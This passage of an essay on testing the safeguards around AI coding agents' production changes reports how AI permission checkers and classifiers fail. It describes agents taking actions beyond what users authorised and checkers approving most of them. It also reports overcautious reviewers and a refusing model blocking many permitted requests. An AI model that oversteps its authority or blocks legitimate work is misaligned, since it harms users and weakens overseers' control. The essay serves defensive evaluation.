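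The people who write the safeguards shouldn't see all the test cases, or they may write rules that catch only those cases. *AgentGuard* drew its rules from agents' failures on 282 tasks and kept another 100 tasks for testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, hid some attacks from Anthropic while Anthropic improved the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions. The improved classifier caught about half of the hidden attacks that the original had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Engineers should therefore rerun the whole test set after each repair.

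### Running the pairs

The isolated copy must have the same checks, reviewers and rollout tool as the real pipeline, but no credentials that work in production. It also needs the jobs that use the changed system, and a clock that engineers can move forward to the end of the month. Human reviewers should know that tests happen but not which changes are tests. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, only the text of the permission prompt was false, so approving it did no damage.

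For each version, engineers should record which safeguard stopped it, how long that took, how much damage the version had done by then, and the reason the safeguard gave. The reason can change how to interpret a result. One of the AI reviewers that Jing and colleagues tested blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of them only because the software couldn't read its answer. It let through 10 of the 80 permitted requests. In a run with a fixed output format, it still blocked every forbidden request and let through 71 permitted ones.

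Engineers can find out what each safeguard contributes by turning them off one at a time. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) planted 65 defects in data-analysis tools. Automatic checks stopped 18 of them, and an AI reviewer stopped all but one of the other 47. When Zhou turned off either of two automatic checks, the reviewer caught every defect that check had stopped. Without the reviewer, 46 defects got through.

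That reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. Most of these objections were about real weaknesses, so some of the apparent false alarms came from imperfect controls. A company that builds its twins carelessly will have the same problem.

### Catch rates and false alarms

Suppose the safeguards catch 7 of 10 seeded changes in one failure class. The 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 40% to 89%, so the safeguards might miss most such changes or only one in nine. Catching 56 of 80 would narrow the interval to between 59% and 79%. Running the same ten changes eight times each wouldn't narrow it this way, because those runs would test the same ten norms. Eighty pairs for each of the six classes would total 480, so a company should start with the two classes where agents seem weakest, wrong targets and hidden dependencies.

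Seeded changes may also be easier to catch than real ones. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audit, the model that found half of the known errors in the documents found 80% of the 20 planted ones. Across all the models tested, planted errors that contradicted another file were easy to find. The models found mismatched schedules in all 27 attempts, but they found wrong descriptions of what a script does in only 6 of 18.

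Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar gap. An early version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The two sets contain different kinds of action, and with only 52 cases in the second, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

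Violations are much rarer in real work than in a test, which makes false alarms more important. Suppose 1 change in 500 breaks a norm. That is about the share of Meta's changes that cause an outage, though nobody has measured the share that break norms. Of 10,000 changes, 20 then break a norm and 9,980 do not. A safeguard with an 80% catch rate that also flags 3% of harmless changes produces:

20 × 0.80 = 16 true alarms

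9,980 × 0.03 ≈ 300 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 20 is real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, people spend 79 hours finding 16 violations, or about five hours per violation.

The table compares this safeguard with Anthropic's early classifier, in which a quick filter flagged anything suspicious and a slower stage re-examined only what the filter had flagged.

| Safeguard | Violations caught, of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
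|---|---|---|---|
| 80% catch rate, 3% false alarms | 16 | 300 | 5% |
| Anthropic's quick filter alone | 19 | 848 | 2% |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 17 | 40 | 29% |

The second stage discards about two real violations along with more than 800 false alarms. For most companies that would be a good trade, because people soon ignore a safeguard whose alarms are wrong 98% of the time.

However, Anthropic's rates are unlikely to hold for unstated norms. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in three coding agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was meant to allow. None of the three blocked these actions significantly more often than authorised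 ones. The checker in OpenAI's Codex, for example, blocked 7% of the unauthorised actions and 10% of the authorised ones.

The checkers approved forbidden actions mainly because they lacked information about the rules. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, the checkers approved 8–26% of forbidden actions instead of 67–92%, and they also blocked fewer authorised actions.

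A test without harmless changes can make excessive blocking look like a large improvement. Switching one checker to a stronger model reduced its misses from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model had refused to answer every request that reached the checker's second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Adding a second reviewer can also block permitted requests. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, the second reviewer overturned the first reviewer's only wrong approval but vetoed 171 permitted requests.

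Companies can use people's attention better by directing it to irreversible changes. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 changes are irreversible and include 10 of the 20 violations. The safeguard with the 80% catch rate then raises 8 true alarms and about 15 false ones on these changes, so about one in three is real. People can investigate 23 alarms properly. The alarms on the other 9,500 changes, 8 true and about 285 false, can trigger an automatic response such as a snapshot and a slower rollout.

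### The log-retention change, worked through

The safeguard would still miss two of the ten irreversible violations, and the log-retention change could easily be one of them. Suppose the payments service has 4,000 log streams, and the finance team's monthly job reads three of them. The shorter retention period goes first to a 1% canary of 40 randomly chosen streams, with a bake time of one day. The canary formula gives about a 3% chance that those 40 include at least one of the three streams the job reads.

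The job must also run during that one day. If it runs every 30 days and the rollout starts on a random day, the canary's chance of catching the fault is 3% / 30, or about 0.1%. The actual chance is even lower, because CloudWatch can take up to 72 hours to delete expired logs, so the job might still succeed that day.

Watching the same 40 streams for a month would raise the chance to only 3%. A canary of half the streams, watched for a month, would include at least one of the three 87.5% of the time, but it would reveal the fault by deleting the logs the job needs.

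A better plan uses delayed deletion:

1. The agent looks through the past 35 days of access records for anything that read logs more than 30 days old. If the records are complete, the finance team's job appears here and nothing has to break.
2. Engineers leave the retention period at 90 days but block reads of logs older than 30 days. They start with a few streams and then extend the block to all 4,000.
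3. The block stays in place for 35 days to cover a month-end close. The system lists every refused read and the program that attempted it.
4. The finance team's job fails and the team complains. An engineer lifts the block on its three streams within minutes, and the job runs again with all its logs intact.
5. After the 35 days, the three streams keep their 90-day period and the other 3,997 change to 30 days.

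Engineers need the list of refused reads because some programs don't fail when data is missing. A reconciliation job might treat the missing logs as days without payments and report a wrong total, and nobody would complain. If the logging product can't block reads by age, engineers can copy the old logs to a locked archive before shortening the retention period, though the job would then need a way to read the archive.

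The plan delays the saving by 35 days, which loses just under a tenth of the first year's total. If all the streams are the same size, the exception for the finance team reduces the saving by less than 0.1%. The finance team may also close the month a few hours late.

Run as a seeded change with its twin, the example should give these results:

| Safeguard | Seeded change | Harmless twin | Logs lost |
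|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on large cuts | Stopped | Stopped | None |
| Tests, policy rules and a payments reviewer | Passed | Passed | All those older than 30 days |
| 1% canary for one day | Passed, 999 times in 1,000 | Passed | All those older than 30 days |
| 35-day block on reads | Stopped at month's end | Passed | None |

Only the block on reads separates the two versions, although it would still miss a yearly audit.

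### Signs that safeguards are failing

A safeguard that passed its tests can still fail later because people stop using it properly. The clearest sign is that owners ignore its alarms. KL and colleagues report that too many false alarms drive engineers at Meta to file paperwork to delete the check. A company can watch for this earlier by counting unopened alarms and blocked changes resubmitted unaltered.

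A check that never raises an alarm may have stopped working. Meta accumulated many checks that no longer measured what they were meant to, because the services had changed. Running a seeded change through each important check every month would show whether the check still works.

Another sign is a growing number of exceptions. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written rules that let some commands skip approval, and the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed programs that can run any code they are given, which has almost the same effect. Claude Code's automatic mode now ignores these broad rules. A company could give every exception an owner and an expiry date, and rerun its seeded changes with the current exceptions in place.

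Near misses are changes that could have done harm but didn't, either because someone happened to stop them or because they happened to do no damage. They make good test cases because they are real, but they can easily go unrecorded because nobody has to write a postmortem. Anthropic collected its 52 real actions from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If a company has thousands of agent changes a month and no near misses on record, most likely nobody is recording them.

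People can also look for missed defects by inspecting a sample of what the safeguards passed. *FaaSGuard* (2025), which describes automatic checks for small cloud programs, inspected a tenth of the functions that had raised no alert and found four hidden defects. Scaling up from that sample suggests about 40 missed defects in total. With 157 valid alerts, that would put the catch rate near 80%, below the 91% that the paper reports.

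A random sample works less well for rare violations. In the earlier example, the safeguard misses 4 violations among roughly 9,700 changes that raise no alarm, and a 10% sample has a 66% chance of containing none of them. The sample should therefore include a much larger share of the irreversible changes.

### Norms that nobody has broken yet

All these tests use norms that someone has already discovered, usually because a change broke them. If the safeguards catch all of 60 seeded changes, their true miss rate for similar changes is probably below 5%, but that limit doesn't apply to changes that break a norm nobody has thought to test. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, likewise warns that finding no misses in its tests of service autoscaling doesn't show that new changes carry zero risk.

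The isolated copy has the same limitation, since it contains only the systems that engineers knew to include. If they leave out the finance team's job because they have never heard of it, the log-retention change looks harmless in every run.

Engineers can partly get around this by treating a known norm as if it were unknown. They remove every document, warning and check that mentions it, run the seeded change again, and measure how much damage the change does before a general safeguard stops it. The block on reads would pass this test for log retention, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the finance team. A cap of 20 servers per change would fail, because the change touches no servers.

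Experienced operators can also identify norms before an outage reveals them. A company could apply the expert-objection test to a random sample of agents' changes that passed every check, and turn each sound objection into a new seeded change. If most of the objections concern rules missing from the company's documents and checks, a high catch rate on the existing tests is weak evidence that few violations are getting through.
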